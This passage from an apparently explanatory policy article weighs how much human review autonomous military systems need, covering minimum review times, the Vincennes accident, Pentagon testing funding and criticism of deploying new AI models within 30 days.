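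The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### What fixed requirements would cost

Military leaders have warned for years that requiring a person at every step would make their forces too slow. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led North American air defence in 2020 and wanted to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" so that forces could decide "at the speed of relevance". Machines would handle the tasks they do well, while people would still make the decisions that raise moral questions. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

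The burden of a minimum review time depends heavily on the target. A five-minute minimum for each review would make it impossible to stop a rocket due to land in 40 seconds. For 1,000 planned targets, it would require about 83 hours of work, which seven people could do in a 12-hour shift. The best argument for the word "appropriate" is that it allows for this difference. But a rule could also do so by setting one requirement for missile defence, another for newly found targets and a stricter one for buildings that have been on a target list for years.

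More human control can also cause deaths, as in the Vincennes accident. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Officials may therefore pay too little attention to the soldiers or civilians who die because a review delayed an interception. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and rules out doing this by never engaging targets.

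These are good reasons to avoid a single fixed procedure, but weaker reasons to skip testing. Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many of its old barriers, but criticise its requirement to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. They also note that the June memorandum does not assign an office to ensure the models are reliable or direct any money to that work. They argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has studied, and then work around it, as the analysts in Somalia did when they stopped using Maven.
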